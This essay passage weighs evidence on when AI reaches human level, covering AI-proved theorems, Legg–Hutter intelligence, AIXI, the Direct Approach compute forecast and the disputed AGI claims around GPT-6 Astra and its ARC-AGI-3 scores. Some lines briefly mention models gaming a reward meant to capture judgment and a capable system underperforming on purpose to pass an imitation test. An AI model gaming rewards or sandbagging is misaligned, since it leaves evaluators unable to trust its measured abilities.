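The 20 November proof of the Riemann hypothesis is more famous but harder to interpret. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on it with Claude for about six weeks. He released four pages of text and 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*). According to VentureBeat, Luke Sernau and collaborators have since cut the proof to about 76,000 lines. The proof is correct, but until more people understand it, nobody can say how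 much is new and how much is a huge combination of known techniques. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that such proofs give people no insight. That is a serious complaint about their value to mathematics, but it doesn't bear on whether the machine had an idea.

The results also cover a wide range of problems. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which catalogues part of the October release, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science and 37 in combinatorics. So many results are hard to explain as a fluke, though a single proof might have been one.

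One reply from sceptics is that people still choose the questions, and VentureBeat agrees that human researchers set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. A colleague told Häggström that AI lacks real creativity because no AI has posed a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts. He points out that AI could not have passed the test yet, because a question takes years to become famous and the best models have been capable of independent mathematical research for less than a year.

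The better reply, which Benson-Tilsen made in 2025, is that when a model does something impressive, people should also lower their estimate of how much general intelligence the task requires. Yudkowsky had similarly argued that people learned something about AI from Deep Blue's victory, but also learned that chess was easier than they had thought. Proving theorems may be another case. A computer can check a proof, so a model can make thousands of attempts, discard the failures and learn from the successes. Few jobs offer feedback that clear. But mathematicians had long considered these problems about as hard as thinking gets, so a sceptic who now says they didn't require general intelligence should name a task that does.

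### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Ordinary research is a reasonable candidate, since none of the six models in Hong's November 2026 test did Epoch AI's own work to an employee's standard. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, though, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 65%. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

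This is roughly what Benson-Tilsen would have predicted, and it is the best recent evidence for his view. The models do well when a computer can check the answer but poorly when someone has to judge what matters. The same pattern would appear, though, if no ideas were missing. A model that stops after one attempt may only need training that rewards a second. Poor judgment might improve if laboratories collected enough research that experts had graded carefully. But nobody knows how to turn good judgment into a reward that a model can't game, so it might not improve, and in that case an idea is missing.

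Both bodies of evidence come from the same autumn, and they are consistent if AI can have new ideas when it has a reliable way to discard bad ones. In that case, less would be missing than Benson-Tilsen thought, because the models would need a way to choose among ideas more than a way to have them. That smaller gap might not be quicker to close.

### Recognising a gap before it closes

Builders need to tell whether a gap requires a new idea or only more work. Slow progress isn't a reliable sign of a missing idea, since the errors in Demski's proofs persisted from version to version and then largely ceased to matter. Steady progress can level off, so it doesn't show that more work will be enough. Even after a gap closes, it may be unclear which kind it was. The model behind the October results is unreleased, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI found a new training idea or only did more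 of what it was already doing.

Sometimes a builder can prove that a gap exists without running an experiment. Demski mentioned that a transformer of any size, the kind of network behind language models, can match nested brackets only to a certain depth, whereas a person can keep going with enough effort. But a limit proved for one component may not apply to the whole system. A network that can write and run a short program can match brackets to any depth.

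It is hard to show that a design is missing an idea, but harder to show that it isn't. A sceptic needs to find only one thing that the design can't do without a new idea. Wang, who saw no major conceptual problem left, would have had to rule out every such thing, including those that nobody had thought of. A list of solved problems can't do that; only a finished system that works could. But showing that an idea is missing doesn't show how long it will take to find.

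Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, who had mostly agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking any. The other named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences that require common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. A few months later, researchers made a big advance on the schemas, though scores stayed below 80%.

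Builders can be asked the reverse question: what is the most impressive thing that you are very confident your system will do within two years? Wang could have answered it in 2011, and his listeners would have learned something by 2013 instead of waiting until 2021.

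## What theory can prove about an unbuilt system

A proof that a design will reach human level would be better than any test, because nobody would have to build the system first. Wang did not expect one. In April 2012, he told Muehlhauser that nobody could guarantee an AGI would be safe, because AI researchers are after "empirical conclusions, not theorems". Evidence can strongly support an empirical conclusion but cannot prove it. He was talking about safety, but the same reasoning applies to whether a design will work.

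### Proof inside a model

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, theorists who later worked at Google DeepMind, describe a game that shows the difference. In each round, somebody tosses two coins and the player guesses how many will land heads, winning both coins if correct. If the coins are fair, one head comes up half the time, and no heads or two heads a quarter of the time each. The player's best strategy is therefore provably to guess one every time.

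If each coin instead lands heads 80% of the time, two heads will come up in 64% of rounds and one head in 32%. A player who relies on the theorem and guesses one will therefore win half as often as a player who guesses two. The proof is valid, but it assumes fair coins, and the only way to find out whether these coins are fair is to toss them.

A proof about an AGI design could show that the system will perform at a certain level if the world has certain properties and the computer has certain resources. Someone would still have to check by observation whether those conditions hold.

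### The Legg–Hutter measure

The game comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, where they propose a mathematical definition of intelligence. Informally, they define it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and rewards and responds with actions.
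- μ is an environment, such as a game, a maze or a job. It determines what the agent observes and when it gets a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
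- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.

An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million. An agent scores well if it can learn many kinds of simple patterns. Deep Blue would score very badly, because it excels in one fairly complicated environment and is useless in the others.

The weights are a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Legg and Hutter point out that intelligence tests depend on it too. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a polynomial can produce the same four numbers and then 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor but welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to good decisions in many environments. The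 weights also depend somewhat on the programming language in which the descriptions are written. Legg and Hutter admit that changing the language can reverse the ranking of two agents, though they expect this to matter little for very intelligent ones.

### AIXI

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score on this measure. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes it in one line:

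a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] Σ_{q : U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_mr_m} 2^(−ℓ(q))

It is easiest to read from the right:

- Each q is a program that might describe the world, and U is the computer that runs it. The last sum covers every program that fits all of AIXI's past observations and rewards, followed by one possible future.
- ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits, so shorter programs count for more.
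- r_k + … + r_m is the total reward from the present step, k, to the end of AIXI's life, m.
- The other sums average over what AIXI might observe (o) and receive as reward (r) at each later step, and each max picks the best action (a) at that step.
- "arg max" selects the action to take now, the one with the highest average reward.

AIXI considers every computable explanation of its experience, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Hutter calls this a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem. He thinks AIXI could learn any learnable task, probably better than any other unbiased agent.

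AIXI shows that a finished theory is not enough to produce a date, because nobody can run it. No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity, K, of every environment. AIXI is only "limit-computable", which means that a program can keep revising its guess at AIXI's next action and will eventually settle on the right one, but nobody can tell when it has settled. Planning also takes far too much computation. With only two possible actions and two possible perceptions at each step, looking 50 steps ahead means comparing 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible futures.

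A builder would therefore have to approximate AIXI. The definition doesn't show how much computing power a useful approximation needs, so people have had to find out by trying. Hutter reports that a scaled-down version with a proof of optimality was still far too slow to run. A rougher one, called MC-AIXI-CTW, learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. He hoped that a variant could learn hundreds of other arcade games from the 1980s. He is confident that the theory will keep advancing but calls the future rate of progress "virtually impossible to predict".

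The builder also would not know how far the system was from human level, because Legg and Hutter could not say how a person would score on their measure. Much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and they wondered whether a person would score much higher than some learning algorithms. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) worked on turning the definition into a practical test, which is not straightforward because nobody can compute the exact score. Any such test has to use a finite sample of environments, so its result is an estimate from data, like any other test score.

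### Wang's objection

Wang thinks AIXI is the wrong ideal, because it has unlimited resources and he defines intelligence as coping with limited ones. Legg and Hutter had considered his definition and called the addition of resource limits "either superfluous, or wrong". They argued that if limits are an unavoidable part of reality, there is no need to mention them. They also argued that if somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They added that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller.

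Wang answered in his online book, *A General Theory of Intelligence*, that although every theory leaves things out, AIXI leaves out a defining feature of what it is supposed to idealise. He argued that systems with and without resource limits have fundamentally different properties, and that a limited system does not necessarily become more like an unlimited one as it gets more resources. In the abstract of *The assumptions on knowledge and resources in models of rationality* (2011), he also argued that minor changes to the traditional theories cannot produce the one he wants.

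A perfect theory of a chess player with unlimited time could leave out most of what a player with one minute has to know. The player with unlimited time can examine every line of play to the end, and so never needs to decide which lines to ignore, which is the skill that a player with one minute needs most.

Legg and Hutter have the stronger argument about the word "intelligent", since most people would apply it to an unlimited machine that could do everything. Wang's point matters more for forecasting, because every builder has limited resources, and the design choices those limits force largely determine whether a system works. But his objection doesn't support his own predicted date. If he is right, a builder can learn very little about NARS from the theorems about AIXI, and he has no comparable theorem about how capable a finished NARS would be.

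### Legg's limits on provable prediction

Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), showed that there are limits to a builder's hope of finding a system that is simpler than AIXI, can run on a real computer, and has a proof of its power.

Legg studied predictors, programs that read a string of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if it makes no mistakes after some point. Legg allowed it unlimited time, memory and data. He again measured complexity by the length of the shortest program that performs the task.

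For every predictor, there is a sequence that it predicts wrongly at every step. One can construct this sequence by running the predictor and writing down the opposite of each guess. Suppose a predictor guesses 0 at first and afterwards repeats the last digit it saw. Its first guess is 0, so the first digit is 1. Its next guess is 1, so the second digit is 0, and the sequence continues as 101010…. The same method works on any predictor, and the program that generates the sequence is only slightly longer than the predictor.

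It follows that powerful predictors must be complex. Suppose a predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n. Any sequence it fails to learn must then be more complex than n. But one such sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, so the predictor's complexity must be at least about n. Legg also proved that such a predictor exists for every n.

Legg also proved a limit on any consistent formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems. Beyond some value of n, nobody can use the system to prove of any particular predictor that it learns every sequence up to complexity n, even though infinitely many predictors do. If such a proof existed for n = 1,000,000, a short program could go through all possible proofs in order until it found one, then output the predictor named in it. The program would consist of a fixed part and the number n, which takes about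 20 bits plus a little overhead. It would therefore be a short description of the predictor, which contradicts Legg's first result that the predictor's complexity is at least about a million bits.

Legg estimated that for reasonable choices the limit is on the order of n = 1,000 bits, which is low, equivalent to about 125 characters of plain text. He concluded that developing very general prediction methods must at some point become mainly experimental, and that the same is true of systems that learn from rewards, because they have to predict which actions will bring a reward. His conclusion supports Goertzel's side of the 2011 exchange.

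But it is weaker support than it looks. The sequences that cause the trouble are extraordinarily expensive to produce. Legg also proved that if some program can generate a sequence in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for its nth digit, one short, fixed predictor can learn it. By the hundredth digit, that allows more than 10³⁰ steps. An AGI would not need to predict sequences that no practical computer could generate, and people certainly can't. The theorems therefore don't show that a human-level system has to lie beyond the limit of proof. (Nor is the short predictor of any practical use, since it works by running an astronomical number of programs.)

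The requirement of complexity is no great obstacle either. A large language model has billions of parameters, but training sets their values from data, so its designers don't have to. Legg's results do rule out having both a short, elegant, computable method and a proof that it can learn everything up to a high level of complexity, so a builder who claims to have both is wrong. If a builder claims only that a design will do office work, these theorems don't help to decide whether the claim is true.

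### Rice's theorem

People sometimes draw a broader conclusion from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that no general procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

No checker can tell, for every program, whether it plays legal chess. If one existed, it could also be used to find out whether any program P ever finishes. We would write a new program that runs P first and then plays legal chess, and give it to the checker. The new program plays chess only if P finishes, so the checker's answer would also tell us whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

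The theorem rules out one method that works for all programs, but a builder needs to understand only one program, so the theorem leaves open whether a builder can know what an AGI design will do before running it. Programmers regularly prove that a particular sorting program puts every list in order. They can do so because they wrote the program and kept it simple enough to follow. A general checker is also possible if it may sometimes return "don't know".

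Rice's theorem also concerns behaviour with no time limit. Anyone can find out whether a program solves a problem within a million steps by running it for that long, but that is an experiment. For an AGI builder, a more serious obstacle to proof is that nobody has defined "human-level" as a precise property of a program, or mathematically described the world in which the program has to work.

### The Direct Approach

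Theory can be more useful when a builder combines it with measurements. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, a report for Epoch AI, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) used a method known as the Direct Approach to try to calculate how much computing power would be enough to train transformative AI. They defined this as AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, and they expected it to do so by automating science.

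One method of estimating how much computing power a system would need to match a human expert starts from the assumption that if a skilled judge can't tell the system's work from the expert's, the system is at least as competent. The reverse doesn't hold, because a program can be superb at Go and play nothing like a person. The method therefore gives only an upper bound, and less computing power might be enough.

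In Hoffmann's scaling law, E is the unavoidable part of a language model's loss. The excess over E equals the average evidence that an ideal judge gains from each token about whether a person or the model wrote the text. A judge who starts at even odds and wants to be 90% sure needs odds of 9 to 1, which takes ln 9 ≈ 2.2 units of evidence. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of data, the excess is 0.246, so the ideal judge needs roughly 2.2 / 0.246 ≈ 9 tokens to be 90% sure.

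Human judges are slower, but Barnett and Besiroglu had no measurements of how much, so they polled Epoch's staff, whose median guess was about 53 times. At that rate a person would need about 470 tokens, or 350 words. The staff also guessed how long a text a model would have to be able to pass off as human to count as transformative. According to Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, the 80% range was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. An average scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens.

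The middle of that range, on a logarithmic scale, is about 21,000 tokens. To pass for that long, the model's excess loss has to fall to 2.2 × 53 / 21,000 ≈ 0.0056, 44 times lower than 0.246. Under Hoffmann's law, each halving of excess loss takes about 90 times as much computation. Training the model would therefore take roughly 3 × 10³⁴ operations, while the largest training run at the time used about 10²⁵.

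To get a date, Epoch AI added projections of spending, hardware and better algorithms. It also lowered the computing requirement to turn an upper bound into something closer to a central estimate. The new exponent is five-sevenths of the way from 25 to the old one, so a requirement of 10³² operations becomes 10³⁰. The published model gives a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a median of 2029, though other versions have had medians of 2033 and 2036.

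| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Work that passes as an expert's shows an expert's competence | Assumption |
| Excess loss equals the ideal judge's evidence per token | Theorem, given a simplified model of language |
| Loss falls with computing power by Hoffmann's law | Measurement, extended about ten powers of ten |
| People judge about 53 times more slowly | Staff guess |
| Text must pass for 2,000 to 222,000 tokens | Staff guess |
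| Spending, hardware and algorithms keep improving | Measured trends with partly guessed rates and limits |

The theorem is the most secure step, but the answer depends far more on the guesses. If either staff guess is wrong by a factor of ten, the computing requirement changes by a factor of about three million. Convergence Analysis studied the model in *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024). The median date moved from 2033 to 2076 when its researchers assumed that people are only two to five times slower than an ideal judge, and to 2057 when they required text to pass for ten times as long.

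The measured step is also uncertain. In April 2024, Epoch researchers tried to reproduce Hoffmann's fit from the published graphs and found that the constants did not match the data. Nobody can measure E directly, so it has to come from the fit, and their own fit raised it from 1.69 to 1.82. That reduces the excess loss in the example from about 0.25 to about 0.15 for the same model. Convergence Analysis ran a version of the forecast with later starting dates and found that the new constants cut the median requirement from 10³⁶ operations to 10³⁴ and moved the median date from 2054 to 2044.

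*Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Sempere, 2023) calls the approach elegant but describes its result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound. It doubts that human judges are merely slow, since they may also interpret evidence as pointing the wrong way. A model might also write almost perfectly but make occasional errors that reveal the text is machine-written, as image generators did with hands.

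Other forecasters were less persuaded. In 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament on risks to humanity. About half were experts and half were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that Epoch's model still implies transformative AI by 2070 when given their estimates of spending and algorithmic progress. When asked directly, the participants gave that outcome less than a 20% chance. They could consistently accept the theorem and reject the forecast, because the forecast also depends on assumptions they did not have to accept.

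The mathematical results of 2026 suggest that the upper bound may be very loose. An AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, even though its proof, which bewildered Moshkovitz, might well have failed an imitation test.

*A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, the post that introduced the Direct Approach, said the method would most likely turn out to be useless for forecasting. Still, the method replaces a vague question about intelligence with measurable quantities. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed showing volunteers a text one word at a time and paying them for quick, well-calibrated judgments about whether a person wrote it. They also suggested testing the method on tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, where we already know how much computing power programs needed. When Epoch AI last updated its model, in March 2024, it still had no reliable data on how quickly trained judges can tell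 whether a person wrote a text.

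## What would count as reaching human level

In September 2026 the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of Nvidia both said that AGI had arrived. Neither said what a system has to do to count as AGI, so nobody could check whether they were right, and therefore whether forecasts of 2030 were too late.

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). The AGI Society quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The company did not officially call Astra AGI (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman described AGI as a "mission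 concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

He was even less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, which took place before the announcement. He said OpenAI had once expected that everyone would recognise the moment AGI arrived, but it hadn't turned out that way. He thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. Brockman knew more about these models than almost anyone, yet he couldn't say which of them had crossed the line. His uncertainty covers only a few months because OpenAI releases models so often, but people who draw the line in different places can disagree by decades about when a system will cross it.

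Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote "AGI has arrived" on X on 6 September. The Next Web (2026) reports that his post also mentioned the 100,000 or more Nvidia chips OpenAI had used to train Astra, and that he was replying to the head of the company that built the data centre. He had made such an announcement before (TechSpot, 2026).

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, a commentary from a research and advisory firm, agrees that Huang gave no definitions. It also criticises Marcus, who helped write *A Definition of AGI* in 2025, for then moving the debate to a different and harder list of requirements. Without an agreed definition, enthusiasts can lower the standard for AGI and critics can raise it.

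### The AGI Society's examination

The AGI Society published its examination of both claims on 10 September. Since neither man had named a test, the society collected the tests and frameworks that researchers had proposed and compared Astra's published results with them. The collection starts with Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game. It includes the coffee test, in which a machine has to go into a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee, and the employment test, which measures whether machines can do the jobs people are paid to do. It also covers video games, robotics and driverless cars.

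Astra had no results of its own on some of these tests. For the imitation game and the Lovelace test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain from its design, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. It also kept the Navier–Stokes proof separate from Astra's results, because a stronger internal model had produced it. That seems right, since remarkable results from a company's separate systems don't show that any one of them is general.

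OpenAI reported very uneven scores for Astra: 97.6% on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark, 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Deciding from these scores whether Astra has reached human level requires a rule for combining them, and the society found "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". The society's leaders have included Goertzel and Wang, who are building rival systems, so it is not neutral. But it used other people's tests and linked to its sources, so readers can check the comparison.

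### One model, two scores

The most widely quoted result came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software that controls which tools a model can use and what it remembers from one step to the next.

In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the record when a game gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results at several levels of reasoning effort, including these:

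| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better with OpenAI's features and no reasoning effort than at maximum effort without them. OpenAI had already complained about the standard harness in July, arguing in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the lack of the same two features had held back GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor.

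There is a case for each score. People who play these games remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so it seems odd not to let a machine do the same. But ARC Prize wants to compare every company's models under the same conditions, and it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, which Astra did not do. If a builder had promised to solve ARC-AGI-3 by September 2026, whether they succeeded would depend on the choice of harness, which the promise probably didn't mention.

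The choice of harness also misled people about the rate of progress. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says the site's own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9%, from a different harness, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard one. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a large jump. On a broader index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Astra scored 61 at launch, the same as the model it replaced. A forecaster who followed that index would have seen no progress in the release that Brockman thought might be AGI.

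ARC Prize compared Astra with about 500 members of the public who played the games. For each level, it took the median number of actions among the players who completed that level. With OpenAI's features, Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels. This is a fairly demanding comparison, because the median excludes players who gave up. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure.

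ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI. It said when it launched the test that a near-perfect score would not prove a system was AGI, and it notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. By November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had also passed 97%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

### Imitation, breadth, work and adaptation

Most proposed criteria require a system to pass for a person, have a wide range of abilities, do people's jobs, or learn as people do.

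Turing chose imitation because he thought intelligence was too poorly defined to test directly. In his test, a judge talks to a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart, which requires no theory of intelligence. The interviewer at Stratechery told Brockman that AI had "obviously" passed that point long ago. If so, that didn't show AI had reached human level, because a system can talk like a person and still be unable to hold down a job. A system far more capable than people would also have to perform below its ability to pass.

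Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, separates how general a system is from how well it performs. Above "No AI" there are five levels:

- Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person.
- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult.
- Expert: at least as good as the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
- Virtuoso: at least as good as the 99th percentile.
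- Superhuman: better than everyone.

*Levels of AGI* classed ChatGPT as "emerging AGI" in 2023, so a builder who uses its scale to predict AGI has to name a level as well as a year. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* notes that the scale doesn't specify the tasks, how many of them a system must perform to count as general, or how to measure the people it is compared with.

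*A Definition of AGI* fills most of these gaps. Hendrycks and colleagues score a system on ten equally weighted mental abilities, for a total from 0 to 100%, where 100% matches a well-educated adult. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 57%. A forecaster could at least predict when a system will reach 100%, but scores just below that are harder to interpret. A system that was perfect at nine abilities but had no long-term memory would score 90%, yet it would have to relearn its job every day.

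A machine's score on a human test is also hard to interpret. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that a machine with a good score can't necessarily do what a person with the same score can do. For example, a person who passes the bar exam can usually also read a client's letter and notice that a page is missing, but a machine that passes would need to be tested for that separately.

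OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Most people who ask when AGI will arrive probably mean something like this. But "most" could be measured by occupations, hours or wages. Which work is economically valuable also changes, because work that AI makes nearly free is no longer worth much, and people spend their money on what AI still can't do. By this standard Brockman's claim looks premature, because no model in Epoch AI's November test did Epoch's own work to an employee's standard.

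Wang's criterion is adaptation. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, writes a system's problem-solving skill at time t as S(t) and argues that intelligence is closer to the rate at which the skill grows, S′(t). He contrasts three cases:

- An ordinary program never improves, so S′(t) = 0.
- A typical machine-learning system improves during training and then levels off, so S′(t) falls towards 0.
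- A system like NARS goes on learning for as long as it runs, so S′(t) stays roughly constant.

He compares this with the original IQ, which divided a child's mental age by their actual age. An eight-year-old who does as well as a typical ten-year-old has an IQ of 10/8 × 100 = 125, having gained ten years' worth of skill in eight.

Astra's network stops changing when its training ends, which seems to put it with the systems that level off. Brockman would presumably disagree, since he told Stratechery that whether a system stores its memories in the network or in a file of notes is a detail, as long as it learns from the user and adapts. ARC-AGI-3 gives him some support because it counts players' actions, which is a way of measuring how much experience they need. But a few hours of puzzles is a short test of learning that is supposed to continue for life. Wang also considered an earlier ARC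 test unsuitable for NARS because it was entirely visual.

### Comparable but not measurable

Wang's 2022 paper raises a more basic difficulty. He argues that two things may be comparable even when there is no scale to measure them on. If Ana beats Ben in both mathematics and French, she is the better student. But if Carl beats Ana in mathematics and does worse in French, their marks don't show who is better, because they don't show how many points of French a point of mathematics is worth. Mathematicians call this a partial order because only some pairs can be ranked.

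Wang thinks this is the most that researchers can expect even for different versions of NARS, since one version may adapt better in some environments and another in others. He would allow a kind of IQ, the percentage of other systems that a system beats, but it would change whenever somebody added systems to the comparison. He thinks common milestones and benchmarks are meaningless for systems built on very different ideas of intelligence. That seems too strong, because an employer choosing between two such systems can compare their work, though Wang would say that the employer was comparing skill rather than intelligence.

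If he is right about the partial order, a system can be neither above, below, nor equal to human level, so there may be no single date on which it reaches that level. Suppose an AI system overtakes a typical professional at proving theorems in 2026, at programming in 2027, at managing a project in 2031 and at learning an unfamiliar job in 2038. People who agree about everything the system can do could still date AGI differently. Someone who requires half of these abilities will say 2027, someone who requires three out of four will say 2031, and someone who requires all of them will say 2038.

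### How wording moves the date

Researchers disagree widely about what counts as AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argued with Peter Norvig in a 2023 essay that AGI was already here. He tells Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that generality and level of ability are separate, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. AGI hasn't arrived by the standard of Joscha Bach, another AGI researcher, who tells Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn better than we do from far less reading.

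At the other extreme is a forecast from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI scientists, economists and other experts who answer regular surveys. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists. The headline date of 2050 is the median year assuming that happens. On the same assumption, the forecast gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

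Multiplying the two parts gives a rough overall forecast:

- By 2039: 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%
- By 2050: 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%
- By 2065: 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%

So 2050 is not the date by which the experts thought AGI 50% likely. That date is somewhere in the late 2050s.

The definition was also very demanding. The system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Falling short in a single occupation would be enough to delay AGI. A footnote in the same publication instead requires beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system that was better than 95% of lawyers but worse than the best would perform well enough in law under the first wording but not under the footnote's.

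The same experts gave earlier dates when the question was narrower. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, twenty years before their conditional median for AGI. They answered in April and May, several months before Astra, so some of them may have changed their minds since.

*AI predictions for 2027* (2026), from the investor Nathan Benaich's annual State of AI Report, includes a forecast that reads, in full, "AGI 2027," with no definition attached. Other forecasts on the list are much easier to check. One is that an agent will fail half as often on unfamiliar tasks after a month of working for customers, with no upgrade to its underlying model.

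The report grades its own predictions, and its record of 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses out of 69 suggests that it isn't lenient. But grading this forecast will require choosing a definition after the outcome is known. Brockman's account implies that the forecast may have come true before it was published, while LEAP's definition would very probably make it a miss.

The wording of survey questions has affected AI researchers' forecasts about five times as much as a year of surprising news. In the survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that beat people at every task was 69 years earlier than the median for the full automation of labour. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that the median for the task question became 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT took almost everyone by surprise. Summaries usually show only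 the earlier dates, from the task question. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers about tasks with those about occupations.

### Who should judge

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once tied commercial rights to the arrival of AGI, and in October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. According to Brockman, the term no longer had that contractual role by the time Astra launched, and he could use it more freely.

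He wanted users to decide whether a system had reached human level, but users see only their own work. Goertzel told Musser that Astra did only what he could have done himself, but faster. That may not impress an AGI pioneer with decades of experience, but someone who can't program at all might think that AGI had arrived.

A better arrangement is for outsiders to set the criteria before anyone knows the result. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, did this by listing ten tasks and agreeing that a system that completed eight would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester reasonably objects that several of the tasks are closer to superintelligence, since one requires Nobel-level scientific discoveries and another requires books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. Hardly any human could do eight of the ten, but Marcus can't make the list harder now without people noticing.

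The list still doesn't settle how to score a system. When Marcus, who helped set the tasks, reviewed the state of AI before Astra, he wrote that no system had solved more than four of them, "or maybe any". If he is unsure whether the score is four or zero, other people will disagree about it too.

The usual objection to fixed tests is that companies train for them. *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) observes that models are approaching the maximum score within months on benchmarks meant to last for years. ARC Prize tries to prevent this by reporting top scores only on private and semi-private sets of tasks, so that a model can't have memorised the answers (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). But a company can still train a model on thousands of similar puzzles. The model would then have a real skill, but its score would exaggerate how well it performs on tasks unlike those puzzles.

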